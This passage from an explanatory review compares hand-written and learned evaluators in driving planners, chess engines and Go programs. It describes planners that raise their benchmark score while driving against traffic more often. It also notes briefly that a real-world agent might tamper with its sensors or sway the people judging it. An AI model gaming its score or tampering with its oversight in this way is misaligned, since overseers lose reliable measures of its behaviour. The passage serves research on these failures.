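The other function, for driving through crowds, is the most cautious of the nine, at 1.02 km per crash. Under it, a car would still count as acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Comparing by distance is a little unfair to the intersection function, because intersections are among the most dangerous parts of a drive. But its result hardly depends on the details. If staying parked carried no penalty, the figure would rise only to about 0.26 km.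 To reach the estimate for drunk teenagers, roughly 2,000 km per crash, its designers would have had to set the collision penalty near 180,000 instead of 10.

Low penalties have a practical purpose, because an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn from a huge penalty never to move, and then it stops improving. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better driver or raise the penalty in stages to its true value. Either way, the designers should write down the true value separately, so they know what they are aiming for.

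Writing down the true value is hard too. Knox and colleagues tried to define progress as the share of the route completed. By that measure, a taxi that always stops halfway is as good as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though they would much prefer the second. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, since governments already put prices on some of the outcomes that are hardest to value. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. Three years after their study, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving researchers still paid too little attention to reward design.

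### Rewards tuned by trial and error

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when designers keep adjusting a reward function until their agent does well. In its survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward function this way.

The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

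Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the true score the agents collected during training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, which means they ordered only about 54% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. For 107 functions written by experts, the correlations between four different learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because each score averaged only ten training runs.

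Repeat runs confirmed that the largest differences were real but smaller than they had first appeared. One reward function averaged a total of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The first gap was larger partly because of the optimizer's curse, since Booth and colleagues had picked out the most extreme pair.

They also watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, work on the task for an hour. Every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone, but 97% of the participants added shaping. Just over half submitted a function whose best policy, or rule for choosing actions, was wrong for some placements of food and water. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that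 did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

The most common mistake was to rate each situation by how good it seemed, forgetting that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. The best policy for that function is to stand at the water and drink forever, because going to the food risks the −1. The task is far simpler than driving, but the same mistake also explains why a car can crash and still gain reward overall, since 500 meters of small rewards outweigh one penalty. Booth and colleagues see their findings as support for treating a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, an approach described in a later section.

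### Learning the reward from human drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning means learning a reward function from demonstrations, in this case recordings of human driving. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early algorithms for it in 2000. They required a reward function under which the expert's action in every state leads to at least as much total reward as any other action. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere and so makes all driving equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred those that make the expert's actions clearly better than the alternatives.

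Real drivers are not perfectly consistent. The maximum entropy method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, allows for this by making better trips more probable without making them certain. In its simplest form, a trip $\tau$ with measured features $f(\tau)$, such as minutes, hard braking and lane changes, has probability

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau')}}$$

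The weights $\theta$ are the learned reward. Training compares the average features of the recorded trips with those the model predicts, and adjusts the weights until the averages match. If four drivers in five wait at a junction for a bigger gap, waiting must be worth $\ln 4$ (about 1.4) points more than going. The scale of the points is arbitrary, because strong preferences followed carelessly produce the same behavior as weaker preferences followed consistently.

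Demonstrations also provide little information about outcomes that drivers almost always avoid. If the recorded trips contain no crash, every increase in the crash penalty makes the model fit slightly better, so no finite penalty fits best. The learned penalty then depends on the limit researchers put on the weights, which means people still set by hand the number that mattered most in the indifference test. Knox and colleagues add that the traditional methods learn only the weights, while people still choose the features. A neural network can replace the hand-chosen features, but the sanity checks can only partly test the reward it learns, and a full check would require already knowing the true reward.

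Many driving programs use imitation learning, in which they learn to predict what a human driver would do, instead of a reward function. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses this method to show how a reasonable proxy can reward the wrong improvement. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so a good imitator does too. Rare hazards are a bigger problem. Suppose a hazard comes up in one situation in 100,000, and a model gives a 50% probability to hitting it. The standard penalty for that prediction is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which adds only 0.000007 to the average penalty. A second model that handles the hazard perfectly but predicts ordinary lane position slightly worse, adding 0.001 to its average penalty, gets the worse overall score.

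Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single objective with a large collection of requirements. Each has its own loss $\ell$, its own distribution of situations $D$ and its own threshold $\tau$ for acceptable loss. The aim is to minimize the probability that the driving program $h$ violates a requirement drawn at random from the population $T$:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell, D, \tau) \sim T}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\Bigr]$$

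Once the program imitates ordinary driving well enough, closer imitation earns no extra credit and can't make up for failing the hazard requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing a finished program needs. If a program violates more than 1% of requirements by a margin of over 0.05, on a loss scale from 0 to 1, it has at most a 5% chance of passing every requirement in a test of 600 fresh ones with 139 examples each. With a margin of 0.001, which would suit collisions better, each requirement needs about 350,000 examples. The guarantee covers only the population of requirements that people have described, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to make that population match what people want.

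### Networks trained to predict a written score

A popular line of driving planners combines both approaches: people write the score and a network learns to predict it. The score comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded city driving that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues presented in *NAVSIM* (2024). A planner sees the sensor data and proposes a path for the next four seconds. The benchmark simulates the car following that path while all other traffic moves as it did in the recording, then computes

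$$\text{Score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, and $DAC$ is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. If either is 0, the whole score is 0. The rest of the score is a weighted average of progress ($EP$), safe time to collision ($TTC$) and comfort ($C$). The benchmark reports the result out of 100.

A car on the road can't compute this score, because it doesn't know exactly where everything is or what other drivers are about to do. In *Hydra-MDP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict it instead. They grouped 700,000 recorded paths into a fixed set of up to 8,192, simulated each one in every training scene, and stored the scores. The network learned to predict each component of the score from camera and lidar data alone. While driving, it scores every path in the set, adds a small bonus for resembling human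 driving, and picks the best one. Predicting the components separately earned a score of 83.0, compared with 80.2 for predicting the total.

Hydra-MDP won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge, and later planners have scored higher. Two from 2025, iPad and RAP-DINO, scored 91.7 and 93.8. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) reports 95.6 for DriveSTA-Scale, which generates 64 candidate paths, refines them and picks one with a learned scorer. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings.

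| Driver | No at-fault collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| PDM-Closed (written rules, perfect perception) | 94.6 | 99.8 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| Hydra-MDP, 2024 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 91.0 |
| DriveSTA-Scale, 2026 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 93.4 | 95.6 |

The learned planners beat the rule-based one, even though the rule-based planner had perfect knowledge of the scene. But DriveSTA-Scale beats the human drivers only on progress and does worse on collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time margin, which few people would call better driving. The 95.6 is also slightly inflated, because Rao and colleagues chose the best version of their network by its results on the test scenes.

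The learned scorer also introduces errors. In one version of DriveSTA trained only on real scenes, the best of the 64 candidates averaged 99.75 on the hand-written score, but the candidate the scorer chose averaged 94.76. Nearly all the lost points therefore came from the scorer failing to choose the best candidate. Scorers also did worse on kinds of paths they weren't trained on. The scorer trained on unrefined paths chose better among unrefined paths (94.42 to 93.86), and the one trained on refined paths chose better among refined paths (94.72 to 93.53).

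### What these planners inherit

Even a perfect predictor of the written score would repeat its omissions. The formula that Li and colleagues print includes driving on the correct side of the road, but they left this term out of training and results because of an implementation problem. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of the score in which the term still had zero weight. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that were alike except that one path in each pair ran against traffic, for 8.8 meters on average. The mean difference in score was 0.002 points out of 100.

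Planners optimized for the NAVSIM score have gained points while complying less with driving direction. Reinforcement learning on the score raised the smaller version of the ReCogDrive planner from 86.3 to 90.5, while its direction compliance fell from 98.0% to 96.7%. Another planner, TOAD, searches while driving for the path with the highest predicted score, and its top candidates also gained points as direction compliance fell.

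Some gains also depended on how the simulator carried out the plans. The benchmark passes each plan to a simulated controller, which smooths out jerky movements before scoring. Zhu and colleagues tested planners over repeated decisions, once with this controller and once with the car placed exactly where the plan put it. With the controller, reinforcement learning cut the number of times the planner Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27, but with exact placement it raised the number from 26 to 111.

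Optimizing the score doesn't always do this damage. NoRD, a planner restricted to a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, raised its score from 73.8 to 84.6 and improved on most of the measures that the score leaves out, including driving direction. It kept its gain under both ways of carrying out plans. NoRD started from a much lower score, so it had more ordinary mistakes to fix. The fixed set may also have helped by leaving it fewer strange paths to choose.

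The benchmark's designers have since written a longer score that includes driving direction and lane keeping. When TOAD used it, direction compliance rose slightly, so adding a term known to be missing can help. But the designers also made a new judgment about which violations to count. As *DriveFuture* (2026) explains, the longer score ignores any violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene. This avoids penalizing a planner for steering around an obstacle, but it also excuses violations that were real mistakes by the human driver.

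Other researchers have returned to learning the judgment from data. *DriveCritic* (2025) collected scenes in which the longer score disagrees with experts or doesn't distinguish well between two paths, and trained a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to choose as the experts did. On these difficult cases, it agreed with the experts 76% of the time, more often than the written scores did. *DriveJudge* (2026) again combines learned judgment with written rules, using a model to decide which rules to apply in each scene.

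## Chess engines, from hand-written to learned evaluation

The rules of chess fix whether a game is won, drawn or lost, so chess engines are easier to compare than driving planners, which researchers have to judge by imperfect scores. The open-source engine Stockfish also allowed an unusually clean comparison between the two kinds of evaluator. From August 2020 until 2023, users could switch between a hand-written evaluator and a neural network while the rest of the program stayed the same.

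Both evaluators do the job Shannon described, scoring the positions where the search stops. The engine then works backward, assuming each player chooses the move that leads to the best score for their own side.

### Deep Blue's 8,000 features

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows how far experts could take a hand-written evaluator. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a chess chip that recognized about 8,000 patterns and essentially added up a value for each one it found.

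Some patterns were as simple as a knight on a particular square, while others combined several facts. The table for rooks had 192 entries for each color, depending on whether an enemy pawn stood on the file (a column of the board), what blocked the rook's way, whether its own pawns were off the file, how many rooks were on the file, and how close the file was to the center. As an exception, a rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn got about half the value of an open file, because the pawn might soon leave the file. This rule was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

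The Deep Blue team set most of the evaluator's weights by hand. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, they spent most of their time before the rematch on the evaluator, and added many features to fix mistakes they had seen in those games. They also used two programs to find problems in the evaluator. One varied the weights of selected features and flagged those that never settled on a value, a sign that the feature might need more context. The team then substantially changed several of these features, including king safety and rooks on files. The other program learned from expert moves and showed that the weights for pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low. The team raised them, and Campbell and colleagues cite some evidence that this improved play.

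A feature that the designers left out could be hard to add later. An earlier IBM machine, Deep Thought 2, could not recognize endgames in which the two sides' bishops move on squares of opposite colors, which are often drawn. The team patched this in software, but that slowed the machine and caused errors at the interface between hardware and software.

### Scoring a position by hand

Stockfish's hand-written function, known as the classical evaluation, was also a sum of terms representing chess concepts. Developers tuned its weights with data from test games, but people chose every term. Most terms had one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame. *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2*, in Towards Data Science, explains that the engine blended the two using a number that fell from 128 to 0 as the game progressed.

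Take an endgame in which White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a8 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. With so few pieces left, only the endgame values count. The 2022 source code of Stockfish gives this calculation:

- White's rook earns 26 points for standing on a file with no pawns and 165 for having 12 squares to move to.
- Black's rook, stuck behind its own pawn, earns 100 points for having 5 squares to move to.
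- Nearly everything else cancels because the two sides mirror each other, so White is 91 points ahead.
- A final rule estimates how hard the position is to win. It adds 12 for each of the eight pawns and 21 for having pawns on both sides of the board, then subtracts 63 because both kings are still on their home rows and a constant 110. The total is −56.

White's advantage is therefore 35 points, or about a sixth of a pawn. Developers kept values such as 165 points for 12 available squares because engines that used them won more test games, not because the rules of chess imply them.

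### Early programs that learned to evaluate

Learned evaluators are nearly as old as computer chess. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that adjusted the weights of its features so that the score of a position moved toward the score found by searching ahead. A program that gave every position the same score would have satisfied this rule perfectly, so Samuel kept the weight for being ahead in pieces fixed. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, trained the backgammon program TD-Gammon by having it play against itself. In its simplest form, the temporal-difference update that it used is

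$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)]$$

where $V$ is the estimated chance of winning and $\alpha$ is a small step size. If the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.70 after a move and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the update raises the earlier estimate to 0.61. At the end of a game, the actual result replaces $V(s_{t+1})$, and over many games this information spreads back to earlier positions. TD-Gammon came close to the level of the best human players.

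### A network fast enough for a deep search

Chess engines were slower to adopt neural networks because a slow evaluator leaves less time for searching. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) puts classical Stockfish at about 100 million positions per second. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a large network trained on games against itself, processed about 40,000.

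Stockfish's solution was NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" network that Yu Nasu invented in 2018 for shogi (Japanese chess). The 2020 version evaluates a position in three steps.

First, it describes the board from each king's viewpoint in a separate list of 41,024 zeros and ones. Nearly every entry stands for one placement of that king and one other piece, such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on e5". A position contains at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so at most 30 entries in each list are 1.

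The first layer then turns each list into 256 numbers. Every entry has its own column of 256 learned weights, and the layer adds up the columns for the entries that are 1, plus a constant. When a knight moves from f3 to e5 and captures a pawn, only three entries change, so the engine updates the old sum $a$ instead of starting again:

$$a' = a - w_{\text{knight, f3}} + w_{\text{knight, e5}} - w_{\text{pawn, e5}}$$

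According to cp4space, this is about ten times as fast as adding up all the active columns, which is about a thousand times as fast as multiplying out the full list. When a king moves, the engine has to recompute that king's sum.

The engine then joins the two sets of 256 numbers, starting with the set for the player whose turn it is, and limits each number to a fixed range. Two layers of 32 units and a single output unit turn them into a score. These layers must run in full for every position, so they are small, with about 17,500 weights compared with 10.5 million in the first layer.

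The network halved Stockfish's speed to about 50 million positions per second, but its more accurate evaluations more than made up for the lost speed. Later versions of the network are larger. In Stockfish's 2025 source code, the first layer produces 3,072 numbers for each king, followed by layers of 15, 32 and 1 units.

### What the network learns to predict

Each training example is a position with two labels: a score $s$ from a search and the result $r$ of the game it came from, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. To combine the two, the trainer converts scores to expected results. Lombardo (2024), in *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks*, gives the conversion as

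$$W(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-a)/b}}$$

and found that $a = 1.28$ and $b = 297.21$ fit 100 million positions from Stockfish's training data. On this scale, the difference between scores of 50 and 550 is more than 30 percentage points, but the difference between 7,500 and 8,000 is less than 1. The network therefore doesn't waste effort on exact scores for positions that are already decided. If the network's own score is $q$, the loss is

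$$\text{loss} = \bigl|\,W(q) - [\lambda W(s) + (1-\lambda)\,r]\,\bigr|^{2.6}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the search score counts relative to the game result. Suppose a search scores a position at 300 points, the game ended in a draw, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. The search score converts to 0.73 and the draw counts as 0.5, so the target is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.66, which is lower than the search score alone because of the draw. If the network scores the position at 150 points, which converts to 0.62, training raises its score a little.

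The search scores used to train the network first came from classical Stockfish, which relied on the hand-written evaluator. The network could still become more accurate than that evaluator because searching several moves ahead scores a position better than the evaluator does alone. The network learned to predict the result of that search in a single step, and Stockfish then used these predictions to search further. Developers could repeat the process by using the improved engine to generate new training scores.

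### The record since 2020

Elo ratings measure playing strength by results. If one player is rated $d$ points above another, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The Stockfish team announced the new evaluator on August 6, 2020. In two large tests, it was about 90 Elo points stronger than the classical function, which corresponds to scoring about 63% against it.

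| Change to Stockfish | Games | Elo change |
|---|---|---|
| Network instead of classical function, one processor thread | 60,000 | +92.8 ± 2.1 |
| Same change, eight threads and more time | 40,000 | +89.5 ± 2.0 |
| Removal of the classical function, first test | 100,000 | −2.4 ± 1.1 |
| Removal, second test | 100,000 | −1.7 ± 1.0 |
| Removal, third test | 100,000 | −1.7 ± 0.9 |

The networks kept improving, and the classical function eventually trailed by about 250 Elo points, which means it would score about 19% against the network. Removing it in 2023 still weakened the engine, but only by about 2 points, because the engine rarely used it by then. In the 2022 code, it mainly handled positions in which one side was ahead by roughly eight pawns or more, where its speed mattered more than its inaccuracy. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that the function made up about a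 quarter of the engine's code and that hopes of using its ideas to improve the network had not been realized.

Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the classical function, introduced a small second network for easily decided positions. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, dropped that network too because it had underperformed in some positions.

Stockfish's developers have since switched to training its networks on evaluations from Leela's. For Stockfish 18, also released in 2026, they used over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For version 19 they used hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Version 18 gained up to 46 points over its predecessor and version 19 up to 44, though improvements to the search account for part of the gain in version 18. Developers also still design some of the network's inputs. Version 18 added inputs for threatened pieces, and version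 19 for pairs of pawns.

### Why developers test by playing matches

Stockfish's developers judge a new network by the games it wins. Their testing system, Fishtest, plays the current engine against a version with the proposed change. Detecting small improvements takes many games. If half the games are draws, the uncertainty after 1,000 independent games is about 15 Elo points either way, far more than most changes gain. Stockfish's official training software includes a script that plays networks from an ongoing training run against each other and ranks them by results.

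Training loss is much cheaper to measure, but it can rank networks in the wrong order. Lombardo trained 16 networks of different sizes on the same data and played them against each other with a tenth of a second per move. Four of them show the pattern:

| First layer | Second layer | Loss on unused positions | Rating within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 0.0035 | +86 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 0.0027 | +114 |
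| 2,048 | 32 | 0.0024 | +104 |
| 2,048 | 256 | 0.0022 | −187 |

The network with the lowest loss predicted scores best but was the weakest player of all 16, because it was so slow that the engine could not search as far. Accuracy on a set of 85,000 chess puzzles was no better than loss as a substitute for matches. Two of Lombardo's later networks differed by 444 rating points but by only 3.5 percentage points in puzzle accuracy, so he stopped using the puzzles.

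Besides speed, the mismatch arises because the loss is an average over recorded positions, while the engine's choice of move depends on how the evaluator ranks the positions that a search reaches. In *Pytorch NNUE training* (November 2020), Linscott reported that Stockfish's best network at the time had a higher loss than weaker networks under one version of the loss function. He also found that more accurate labels could make a network worse. Training from scratch on a billion positions labelled by searches 20 moves deep (counting each player's move separately) gave far weaker play than training on positions labelled by searches 5 moves deep, perhaps because a small network could not learn to predict what the deeper search would find.

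Matches have limits as a test too. The Stockfish FAQ explains that rating differences depend on the time allowed, the opening positions and the opponents. If two versions share a weakness, a match between them may never reveal it, because neither can exploit it.

### Fortresses and other weak spots

A fortress is a position in which one side is well ahead in material but can't break through the other's defenses. With correct play the game is a draw, but an evaluator may still score it as a large advantage. Searching further often doesn't help, because the stronger side can shuffle its pieces for dozens of moves without the score changing.

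Chess has a rule for such cases: a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The 2020 network received no information about this count, so the engine made a hand-written correction to its output. In the 2022 code, if $n$ is the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, counting each player's separately, the final score is

$$v' = v \times \frac{195 - n}{211}$$

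After 50 such moves, the score is about a quarter below its value at the start of the count, and after 99 it is about half that value. A line of play that only shuffles pieces therefore looks worse than one that makes progress. The correction is crude because it lowers the score of a slow but winning plan as much as it lowers a fortress's.

Stockfish 18 uses a more flexible method, called Correction History, to adjust evaluations during the search. When the search result for a position differs from the evaluator's score, the engine records the difference and applies part of it to similar positions, such as those with the same pawn structure. If positions with one pawn structure keep turning out worse for White than their initial scores, the engine lowers White's score in other positions with that structure. The Stockfish team credits this and other search changes with significantly better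 handling of fortresses and stalemates. The method can correct only errors that the search uncovers, so the engine can still misjudge a fortress if the search doesn't look far enough ahead to reveal it.

Another weakness appeared in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. A bishop can start in the corner, trapped behind its own pawn, which hardly ever happens in ordinary chess. The developers corrected the network's play by adding a hand-written penalty of 150 points for each bishop trapped this way. The training data had probably contained too few examples for the network to learn how bad the position was.

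### What makes learning safe in chess

The most important safeguard is that the rules of chess determine who won, independently of the evaluator. If a network or a hand-written function overrates a kind of position, the engine plays toward it, loses games and fails its test. The driving planners that gained points while complying less with driving direction had no such independent check, because the benchmark used to train them also measured their success.

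Chess developers can also play 100,000 test games to measure a change worth only 2 Elo points, because a lost game harms nobody. Nobody could measure a car's crash rate that way on public roads. For goals such as a user's long-term well-being, there may be no agreed result to count.

A chess engine has an exact world model, so it can compute which position follows from each move. When its search reaches checkmate, it uses the true result instead of the evaluator's estimate. A robot that predicts the outcome of a plan can be wrong about both the outcome and its value. No chess move can change the rules or what counts as a win, whereas an agent acting in the real world might tamper with its sensors or influence the people who judge it.

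Engines can generate as much relevant training data as they need because they train on the same game they will play. Even a small change in the rules can make that data less relevant, as the trapped bishops of Chess960 show. Even when the rules stay the same, ordinary play may leave some positions unexplored. In Go, opponents trained to look for such gaps have found serious ones in value networks trained through self-play.

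## Go programs and the positions their value networks misjudge

Go programs use learned evaluators for the same purpose as chess engines, and the best are far stronger than any human player. Yet *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) recounts how in 2022 an amateur named Kellin Pelrine defeated KataGo, a program stronger than AlphaGo. He used a strategy that another program had found by playing against KataGo until it exposed a gap in what KataGo had learned.

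### Why nobody wrote a strong Go evaluator by hand

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to control more of it. A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, an empty point next to it. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal Go positions at about $10^{170}$, with roughly 250 possible moves per turn. The lack of anything like a rook's value was a greater obstacle to a hand-written evaluator than the game's size, since chess is also too large to search to the end. All stones are alike, and a group's value depends on whether it will survive. That can take dozens of moves to settle and can depend on stones across the board. Programmers wrote rules for local patterns for decades, but their programs remained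 weak. The best programs before AlphaGo mostly scored a position by finishing the game many times with partly random moves and counting the wins.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, used a value network to predict the winner from a position. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), training on whole games led the network to memorize them, because successive positions are similar. DeepMind instead trained it on 30 million varied positions from self-play. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that AlphaGo's only loss to Lee followed a move it had not anticipated.

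### Learning from self-play results

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games, and AlphaZero soon applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi. A single network takes a position $s$ and returns $f_\theta(s) = (p, v)$, where $p$ gives a probability for each legal move and $v$ runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

The program plays against itself, searching before each move. Every position then becomes a training example $(s, \pi, z)$, where $\pi$ is the share of the search that went to each move and $z$ is the final result, 1 or −1. Training minimizes

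$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the first term is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$, and training raises that value. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities toward the search's choices. If the search split its effort 75 to 25 between two moves and the network gave each 50%, this term is 0.69, and it falls to 0.56 when the network matches the search. The last term penalizes large weights.

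This loss uses no human opinion about any position. But $z$ is the result of a game between two copies of the same program, so if neither copy detects that a group can be captured, the result labels the position as safe.

Learning directly from results may not be the best method either. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) tested a simpler rule based on value iteration, which moves a position's value toward the best value available one move later. On a 9-by-9 board, an AlphaZero-style program played better with these values than with its own, using the same amount of search.

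### Averaging over the search tree

Stockfish passes the best score up its search tree. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which averages instead. On each visit, the search walks down the tree from the current position, adds one new position and evaluates it with the network. When it is the program's turn at position $x$, the walk continues to the next position $c$ with the highest

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, p(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(x) - 1}}{1 + N(c)}$$

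$N$ is the number of positions in the tree at or below a given one, and $\bar V(c)$ is the average of their values. The second term, scaled by a constant $\alpha$, favors moves that have a high probability under the network but that the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the program subtracts this term and follows the move with the lowest total. After the search, it usually plays the move it visited most.

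Suppose the first 100 visits to a move average 0.9, and the search then finds a reply that wins for the opponent. If the next 100 visits follow that reply and score −1, the average drops to −0.05 and the search shifts to other moves. Averaging also dampens the upward bias that Sorg and colleagues found in planners that take the maximum of noisy estimates. Averaging does not help if the network makes the same mistake throughout a branch. If the network also scores the position after the winning reply at 0.9, the search is unlikely to explore that reply.

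DeepMind's MuZero (2020) runs a similar search without being given the rules. It encodes its observations as a list of numbers called the hidden state. A learned model predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward for each action, and another part of the network gives move probabilities and a value for each hidden state. Training fits the rewards, values and move probabilities, but does not require the hidden state to describe the board. In Atari games, where points arrive during play, the target for the value is the sum of the next $n$ discounted rewards plus a discounted value estimate for the state that follows them. MuZero roughly matched AlphaZero at board games, but its predictions of hidden states and rewards can be wrong, as well as its value estimates.

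### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In theory, an idealized form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested how far KataGo was from that ideal. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

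The attacker's network started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo. Wang and colleagues trained it only on its own turns, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's to predict the replies. It first faced early versions of KataGo that didn't search. As it improved, it faced stronger versions, and finally the strongest network with up to 131,072 visits per move.

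### The passing attack

The first successful attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker took one corner and left stray stones in areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game.

The result depended on the scoring rules. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would have clearly won under that method. The matches used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, under which an empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones, so the stray stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory.

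KataGo's passing was a mistake under the rules of these games, though it would have done no harm under human scoring. Some people suggested that KataGo was following human conventions, but Wang and colleagues reply that it had trained under those rules, received the rule settings as an input, and had its options for human-style passing switched off.

A hand-written patch stopped the attack. It forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the outcome, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. But the patch caused a new mistake in seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to move and lost by 25.5.

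### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. This attacker builds a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but it typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

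| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 973 of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. The attacker used only 600 visits. It is a poor Go player, and one of its makers, a novice, beat it convincingly.

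Pelrine, a member of the team, learned the strategy from the game records. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won after giving it nine free stones. He also beat Leela Zero, another strong program. The trained attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero without ever having practiced against it.

### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information mainly between neighboring points. Wu thinks it learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. For example, a stone that receives a total of three from the east and has one liberty of its own passes a total of four to the west. This gives the right answer for a group that branches like a tree,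 but in a ring the network can count the same liberties again as the total travels around, so a ring with 4 liberties might look as safe as one with 8.

In many positions that KataGo misjudged, cutting the ring removed the error, even when the inner group remained surrounded. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few to make a more complicated counting method worth learning. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

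Other programs also misjudge rare patterns. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) found inaccurate values for *ishinoshita*, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures in return, and suggests that the training data contained too few examples. Self-play may keep such positions rare because the search avoids them. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a chess position that a network scored as even (0.004) although it was losing (−0.82). The usual search didn't visit the position, so the network couldn't correct the error through self-play. The paper proposes a search that seeks out such positions.

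### Defenses and new attacks

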